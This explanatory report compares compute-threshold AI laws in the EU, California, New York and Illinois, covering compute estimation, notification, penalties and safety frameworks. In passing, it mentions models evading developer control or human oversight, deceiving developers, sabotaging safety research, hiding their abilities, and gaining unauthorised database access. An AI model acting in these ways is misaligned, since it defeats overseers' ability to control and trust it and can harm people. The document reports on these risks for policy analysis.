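# What developers must do when an AI model crosses a training-compute threshold, and whether the burden is proportionate

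## What is a training-compute threshold, and which laws attach duties to one?

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, above which training an AI model brings legal duties for its developer. Legislators have used computation to pick out the models most likely to cause severe harm because developers can estimate it before training begins, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

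A developer whose model crosses the threshold may have to notify a regulator, publish a plan for handling severe risks, test the model, protect it against theft and report accidents. These duties take staff and money. The same duty can be trivial for one developer and heavy for another, and it can be useful for some models but not others.

### Estimating training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them by running text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Each addition or multiplication during training is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of these operations. It doesn't measure how fast the chips run.

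For most purposes a short formula is enough:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give C ≈ 6PD as one acceptable method for large language models, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Passing the token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more operations.

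Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

That is slightly above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American threshold of 10^26. To reach the American threshold when trained on the same text, the model would need about 830 billion parameters.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example, the European Commission gives Nvidia's H100 chip a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and assumes that training achieves half of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the model above in about four weeks. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them nearly eight months.

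The Commission states the six-operations rule for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used on every token, so it defines P as the total number of parameters. Many developers now build large models as a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should be the number of parameters active on a given token, because the laws count operations and idle parameters add none. The choice of P can determine which developers have duties. Suppose a mixture-of-experts model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active, and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as before. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the American line as well.

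For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission expects providers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities: the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The total excludes safety testing, failed experiments that taught the staff something but did not affect the model, and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate (distillation).

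None of this gives an exact number, and the Commission accepts estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. With that margin, the true figure in the 1.2 × 10^25 example could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to about 1.6 × 10^25, so it could be above or below the EU threshold. The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

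The American statutes give much less detail on how to count compute. California's, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. New York and Illinois use the same wording. None of the three definitions comes with a method of estimation, an error margin or a list of exclusions, so a developer near 10^26 has to settle those questions itself.

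### The four laws and their dates

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its chapter on general-purpose AI models has applied since 2 August 2025. No one could enforce the chapter's duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

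California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendments brought it much closer to California's law.

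The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the third comprehensive state law of its kind. The act requires the largest developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor do not begin until January 2028.

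The threshold of 10^26 operations dates to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which used it to trigger reporting to the federal government, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the state legislatures kept the threshold.

Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills. The think tank CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the American bills with the European rules up to June 2026, finds broad agreement on what developers of such models should do, but much less on which models to cover. By its account, the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any state law.

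### Compute for the model, revenue for the company

The EU AI Act bases a developer's duties on what a model can do and how much compute was used to train it. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission's working test is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. Anyone who develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever they are based, and has some duties under the Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities, and gives its provider a second, heavier set of duties.

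A model above the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, and it is up to the provider to submit evidence that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission may also designate a model with less compute as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or reach warrant it. The laws in the three states instead define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer above that threshold has no procedure for showing that its model is harmless, and a model below it is outside the definition however capable it is.

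None of the four laws relies on compute alone, so an enormous model that only forecasts the weather would fall outside all of them. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only turn speech into text. Its training compute is ten times the figure for a general-purpose model, but it doesn't count as one because it does only one task. The state laws similarly cover only "foundation models", which must be trained on broad data, produce general output and be adaptable to many tasks.

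Unlike the EU, the states also classify developers by revenue. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer, and one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Large frontier developers have most of the duties, and other frontier developers have only a few. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a small laboratory in a high-revenue corporate group is large from the start. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a start-up whose sales pass $500 million during 2027 becomes large in 2028.

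The EU and state laws can treat the same company very differently. In California, a firm with $60 million in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer but not a large one, so most of the statute does not apply to it. In the EU, the same firm is the provider of a systemic-risk model, which puts it in the same category as the biggest companies in the industry. A firm with $5 billion in revenue that stops at 5 × 10^25 FLOP has no frontier-developer duties under the three state laws, but it has the full set of duties in the EU.

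The categories are nearly uniform among the states. Policy analyst Justine Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two laws have the same scope apart from a few qualifiers. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities.

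All of these thresholds can be changed. The European Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold itself through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation made under powers the AI Act grants. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. From January 2027, it must report every year on whether the legislature should redefine "frontier model" or either class of developer. It must consider whether a company could tell before training begins that it will be covered, and whether outsiders could check.

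The table below shows which kinds of duty each law imposes on the most heavily regulated developers, which are providers of systemic-risk models in the EU and large frontier developers in the states. For Illinois, it shows the law as it will stand in 2028. "Partly" marks a duty that exists only in a limited or indirect form, such as when a developer must describe and follow its own security practices but the law sets no standard for them.

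| Law | Notify or register | Safety framework | Public report on the model | Model evaluation | Compliance audit | Security of weights | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

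### Two senses of proportionality

People who call a rule disproportionate can mean that it demands too much for the developer's resources or for the risk the model poses. The opening findings of SB 53 address both concerns. In one, the California legislature aims to follow the frontier of AI research "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In another, it expects developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the finding about risk almost word for word.

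A reporting rule can be out of proportion to a company's resources even if the reports are worth having. For example, if two companies must each produce the same reports, and the work takes three employees a full year, a company with 5,000 staff will barely notice, but a company with twelve will spend a quarter of its year's work on them.

For the second, suppose two companies of equal size and wealth each have a model above the threshold. One model can give expert help to somebody building a biological weapon and the other cannot. Both companies can afford the same costly safeguards, but requiring them of both would be out of proportion to the risk in at least one case.

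The revenue threshold in the state laws is a rough measure of a company's resources, and the compute threshold is a rough measure of risk. Revenue does not show how much money a company has free to spend on compliance, and the European Commission itself calls training compute an imperfect proxy for a model's generality and capabilities. The Commission's test of what counts as a general-purpose model is supposed to track what the model can do, but the Commission chose compute partly because it is easy to calculate, which saves resources for the many companies that need to check whether the rules apply to them.

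The two senses can also conflict. A twenty-person company with a dangerous model deserves relief under the first and full duties under the second. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings, included in AGORA's copy of SB 53, that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

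## Whom must a developer notify, and who can punish it?

Suppose a company with $5 billion in annual revenue plans to train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and offer it in Europe and across the United States. The model will cross both thresholds, so the company will have duties under all four laws. The EU requires the company to report the model, usually around the time training starts. New York and Illinois require a filing about the company, and California has no register.

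### Notice to the European Commission

Under the rule reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or after it becomes known that the model will cross it.

The second starting point will nearly always come first, because a developer has to reserve the chips for a run of this size well in advance. In its guidelines, the European Commission therefore tells providers to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. On 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at half their peak speed, the company's run would take about three months, so the Commission should hear of the model at least about three months before release.

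A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must still keep counting the model's training compute, even after release. A model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in its main run would cross the threshold if its developer used another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning.

The notice is short. It must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider arrived at the estimate, including any approximations. Providers file it through EU SEND, a confidential document platform described in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. These steps are little work for a company that can afford such a training run. The expense comes from the heavier duties that now apply to the model.

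### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

The company can use the same filing to argue that its model is not among the most advanced and so poses no systemic risk, though the Act allows for this only "exceptionally". Since training may not have started, the evidence will often be a forecast, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The European Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and expected use of tools.

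In the Commission's view, a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk, so a provider can't win the argument by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission counts them only towards the separate duty to reduce the risk.

Filing the arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. The duties apply in full from the moment the model qualifies and end only when the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the arguments. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision, so a provider with a good case could spend months complying with rules that turn out not to apply to it.

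The exemption is most useful to developers just above the threshold. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the best models improve, so it should become easier to show that a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP is well behind them. The Commission will also consider how far a model exceeds the threshold. The company in the example, at 20 times the threshold, would find it very hard to justify an exemption. Any exemption is provisional, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

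The Commission can designate models below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons. If a provider should have notified the Commission and did not, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider, whose duties then date back to the day the model qualified.

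Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, but sets no date for the first list. Businesses that build on AI models could use the list to see which ones are subject to the heavier duties.

### Registration in New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs, according to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). The regulator is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

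According to Gluck's summary, the developer must provide a statement giving every name under which it does business, its principal place of business, its New York offices and three points of contact. A privately held developer must also list everyone who has held at least 5% of it or its parent in the past five years, while a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

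From the items on Gluck's list, New York will learn who owns the company and whom to call, but nothing about the model itself, such as how much compute the company used or what the model can do. DIGIT could change this by regulation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), as reproduced by Public.Law, lets the office consider additional reporting requirements in the interest of safety and transparency.

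DIGIT charges large frontier developers pro rata for the full cost of running the program, so each company's bill depends partly on how many others are covered. If the program cost $3 million a year and six companies split it equally, each would pay $500,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing.

A developer that fails to file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day and still owes any unpaid share. That comes to $365,000 a year, so for a company with $5 billion in revenue, the ban on operating in New York without a current statement is probably the more serious threat.

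DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, just over seven weeks before the deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The office will publish the names of the developers that have filed, but not their contact details.

Illinois requires a similar statement from the same date, but developers must file it every year. It must give the developer's identity, principal place of business, Illinois addresses, ownership and contacts, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins. Developers file it with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also charges them pro rata fees. A company active in both states will therefore file much the same information with two regulators and pay fees to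 both.

### Why California may not know who has crossed

As enacted, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) does not require developers to tell the state when a model has passed 10^26 operations.

The state should still find out about large frontier developers that obey the law. They must publish a safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Smaller frontier developers are harder to identify. They must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model, but it need not state the training compute. A start-up could train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, use it only in-house and remain unknown to the state unless it had an incident to report or an employee came forward.

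Registration only partly solves this problem. A company that miscounts its operations, or decides that an ambiguous part of its training doesn't count, will not register in New York or Illinois either. The EU's notice includes a compute figure, but the provider calculates it. Regulators therefore need a way to find developers that stay silent. The European Commission has opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with model providers, and another for businesses that build on a model to report its provider. California's law protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the attorney general.

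### South Korea

South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the government set by decree under its AI Basic Act. The Act has been in force since January 2026. Article 32 requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system above the threshold. They must also set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The minister can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

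### The AI Office's powers and fines

The European Commission has by far the widest powers, which it exercises through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model (Future of Life Institute, *Article 91*). If these aren't enough to tell whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate models to investigate systemic risks, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluations (European Commission, *Article 92*).

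These evaluations can be intrusive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows the European Commission to request access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. This access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, since the logs might reveal what the evaluators are testing for.

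After an evaluation that raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can request that the provider reduce the risk. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply with these requests. In urgent cases involving a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has found an apparent infringement.

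The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €5 billion could be fined up to €150 million, while one with a turnover of €60 million could be fined up to €15 million, a quarter of its turnover.

Those are maximum fines, and the Commission must follow a procedure before imposing one. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and weigh the gravity and duration of the infringement as well as proportionality. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

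### Penalties in the three states

The three state laws rely mainly on lawsuits by state attorneys general, and none gives a regulator comparable powers to inspect a model.

In California, only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty under SB 53, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on severity. Section 22757.15 limits the penalty to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a prohibited false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but SB 53 provides no civil penalty if they don't. The whistleblower rules bind every frontier developer, and an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for an injunction and legal fees.

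In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation by a large frontier developer and up to $3 million for each later one. Gluck notes that the attorney general can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could require the company to do or stop doing something. DIGIT handles the daily penalties for registration failures itself. Illinois has the same limits, and only its attorney general can enforce the law.

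| Law | Regular filing that identifies the model or developer | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice for each systemic-risk model | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | None | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Company statement every two years | DIGIT and the attorney general | $1,000 a day for registration failures; otherwise $1 million, then $3 million |
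| Illinois SB 315 | Company statement every year | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a company with $5 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.02% of a year's sales. The European maximum is 150 times that share. The gap could be narrower if a company commits several violations, because the state penalties apply to each one. SB 53 has no rule for counting them, so if a developer skips a test required by its framework ten times, a court could count one violation or ten. Even ten maximum penalties would take only 0.2% of this company's revenue, so the state laws probably depend more on publicity and companies' wish to avoid a public lawsuit than on the fines.

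### Enforcement up to December 2026

No regulator appears to have fined a developer under any of the four laws as of early December 2026. New York and Illinois could not have done so, because their laws do not take effect until January.

The AI Office has so far relied on discussions with providers, which began in 2025, before the formal enforcement powers applied. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these "technical compliance dialogues" the first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

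Cooperation in that first year was uneven. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reported that an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found gaps in the summaries of training data that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. Notices to the Commission about systemic-risk models are confidential, so the count doesn't show whether providers had submitted them. But the gaps suggest that a legal duty without a credible threat of fines had not secured full compliance.

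The Commission has opened a formal case about generative AI under another law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it began investigating the social network X after manipulated sexual images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

In the United States, California has opened an investigation of OpenAI, while New York is still hiring staff to enforce its law. In September, Governor Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit had a designated leader but was still recruiting staff, EconoTimes reported.

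## Do the laws set safety standards, or make developers keep to their own?

California's SB 53 lets the state seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework, but it does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. The developer decides that when it writes the framework. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires providers to reduce the risks from their models, although providers still propose how much risk is acceptable.

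A procedural duty requires a developer to take certain steps, such as writing a plan, publishing it and following it. A substantive standard requires a result, such as not releasing a model above a stated level of risk. If the worry is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a procedural rule makes the company write down how much help would be too much and then keep to that limit. Under a substantive rule, the legislature or a regulator sets the limit, and the company can't release a model that exceeds it, even if the company disagrees with the limit.

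The state laws mostly make developers keep to their own standards. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists similar duties for Illinois: "create, implement, publish, and annually update". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "substantially harmonized".

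The European duty comes closer to setting a safety standard. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". A provider that studied a serious risk, described it honestly and then did nothing about it would be in breach, whereas in California this would be lawful if the provider's own framework allowed it.

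### The ten subjects of a California framework

The largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required them. In the findings of SB 53, the California legislature called this an industry best practice but judged that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough. The statute now requires a large frontier developer's framework to describe how it approaches ten subjects:

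1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
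6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing the company internally so that staff carry out all of this
10. managing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight

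"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

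SB 53 uses those figures only to define what the framework must address. It doesn't forbid a developer to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Under the second subject on the list, the developer chooses its own thresholds, and the fifth sets no minimum amount of outside assessment. A framework that provided for only rare use of outside assessors would arguably satisfy the statute.

### How a promise becomes a legal duty

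The words "implement" and "comply with" make a company's framework legally binding. If the framework promises two weeks of outside testing before every release, a company that tests for only one week now breaks state law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. Before 2026, it risked mainly embarrassment. A competitor whose framework never promised outside testing can release its model without any and not violate the law.

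The duty is therefore real, but what it requires varies by company, and the most careful company has the most commitments it could breach. This gives developers' lawyers good reason to prefer vague wording, such as "we may consult external experts where appropriate", to a specific commitment such as "two weeks".

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making them about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

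SB 53 calls for "due care" in its findings, which state the legislature's intent, and the New York State Legislature repeated the call in its own statement of intent. The phrase resembles a general standard, and a court might use it to interpret the duties that follow, but it doesn't itself create a duty that an attorney general could enforce.

### Europe's duty to reduce risk

Article 55 has no figure comparable to California's 50 deaths. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces a definition of systemic risk that covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they can spread at scale. A provider told only to "mitigate" such risks would not know when it had done enough.

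The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a method. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, and providers can choose whether to sign. Before releasing a systemic-risk model, a signatory must go through four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks that the model could pose.
2. Analyse each one, by testing the model, working through scenarios and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
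3. Compare the results with acceptance criteria that the provider set out and justified in its framework.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, add safeguards and start again from the first step.

After the third step, the Code's signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, as necessary.

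The acceptance criteria are normally risk tiers. These must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a provider might define a lower tier for models that help skilled people exploit known flaws, and a higher one for models that find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves. Its framework might let it sell models in the higher tier only to vetted customers. The provider must also apply a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and users may get around its safeguards. The provider might therefore have to treat a model that scored just below the higher tier as if it had reached that tier.

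CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers still decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. But the Code requires them to define the risk tiers in advance, so they can't choose the acceptable level after seeing the test results, with a launch date approaching.

The Code also limits how weak a framework can be by requiring it to be "state-of-the-art". METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code's definition of that term as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The AI Office could therefore object to a framework that is honest and faithfully followed but well behind what other companies do, while California's attorney general could not object on that ground.

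| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quality of the framework | Must address the ten subjects | Must be state-of-the-art |
| Who sees it | The public, with some redactions allowed | The AI Office, unredacted |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| After a change | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with a log of what changed and why |
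| Condition for releasing a model | Whatever the framework says | The provider has found the risks acceptable under its own criteria |

Signing the Code does not by itself prove that a provider complies with the AI Act, and a provider that refuses to sign must still reduce risk. Under *Article 55*, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. A provider can thus write its own rules, but in Europe it has to persuade a regulator that they are good enough. It is still unclear how much the AI Office will demand.

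### SB 1047 and its replacement

California's legislature first passed a more substantive bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent them from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable care" is a familiar standard from negligence law. It sets no numerical limit, but a court applying it would decide whether the company's precautions were good enough, and a company couldn't defend itself simply by showing that it had followed its own plan.

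According to Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, the bill would also have required third-party audits and the ability to shut a model down, and imposed liability for catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Tran reports that Newsom shared the aim of preventing catastrophes but argued that the bill would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and did not suit the pace of the technology.

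Newsom then convened a group of researchers and policy experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report in June 2025 recommended "targeted interventions" that would balance the technology's benefits against its most serious risks. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, revised SB 53 to fit the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it that September.

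The legislators who passed SB 53 chose to leave out a duty of care, having seen SB 1047, which included one, fail. This helped them win over some former opponents. Tran names the investor Martin Casado and the former White House adviser Dean Ball among critics of SB 1047 who praised SB 53. OpenAI, Meta and Google still lobbied against SB 53, and Anthropic was the only major developer to support it openly.

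### Why start with transparency?

There is also a principled reason to leave the standard out, since nobody yet knows what it should be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, society may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues trace this "trust but verify" approach to the working group's report.

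Events since 2025 give this argument some support. Singer and colleagues note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A detailed standard written in 2024 could easily have focused on the wrong dangers, and a statute takes longer to amend than a framework.

But the argument depends on checking, and there is little of it in California. Unlike the AI Office, the state can't inspect a model, and legislators removed audit requirements from both SB 53 and New York's law before they passed. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

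Critics can also point out that a company can easily change its framework. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that can break into well-defended networks by itself. The company trains such a model, sees that a competitor is already selling one, and deletes the rule. SB 53 requires the company to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require the justification to be a good one, so it would be enough to say that a competitor had already released such a model, as long as that was true.

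The company might not even have to publish the change before releasing the model. SB 53 doesn't state that the old version stays in force until the new one is published, so a developer could argue that it may release the model under the new rule and explain the change up to 30 days later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release.

Supporters of transparency can reply that a company that weakens its framework must at least do so publicly, so employees, customers and legislators can react. That is better than letting it weaken the framework secretly, but it does little to protect a company from commercial pressure. A developer that keeps a strict rule may lose sales to one that has dropped it, and the law treats both the same.

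### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over a framework under SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework required special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

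OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies.

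The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and saw no ambiguity. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

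The complaint was possible because OpenAI had published both its framework and its safety report, so outsiders could compare them. Because of SB 53, they could allege a breach of the law rather than just hypocrisy. To that extent, transparency worked as its supporters hoped.

But the argument was about the meaning of a sentence OpenAI had written. If the company had added the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy" to its framework a week before the launch, and had published and explained the change, the Midas Project would probably have had no case, even though the model and its safeguards would have been the same. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

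A company's own thresholds can still have serious consequences for it. In August 2026 OpenAI said that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, which the company rather than any state had set, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security in place.

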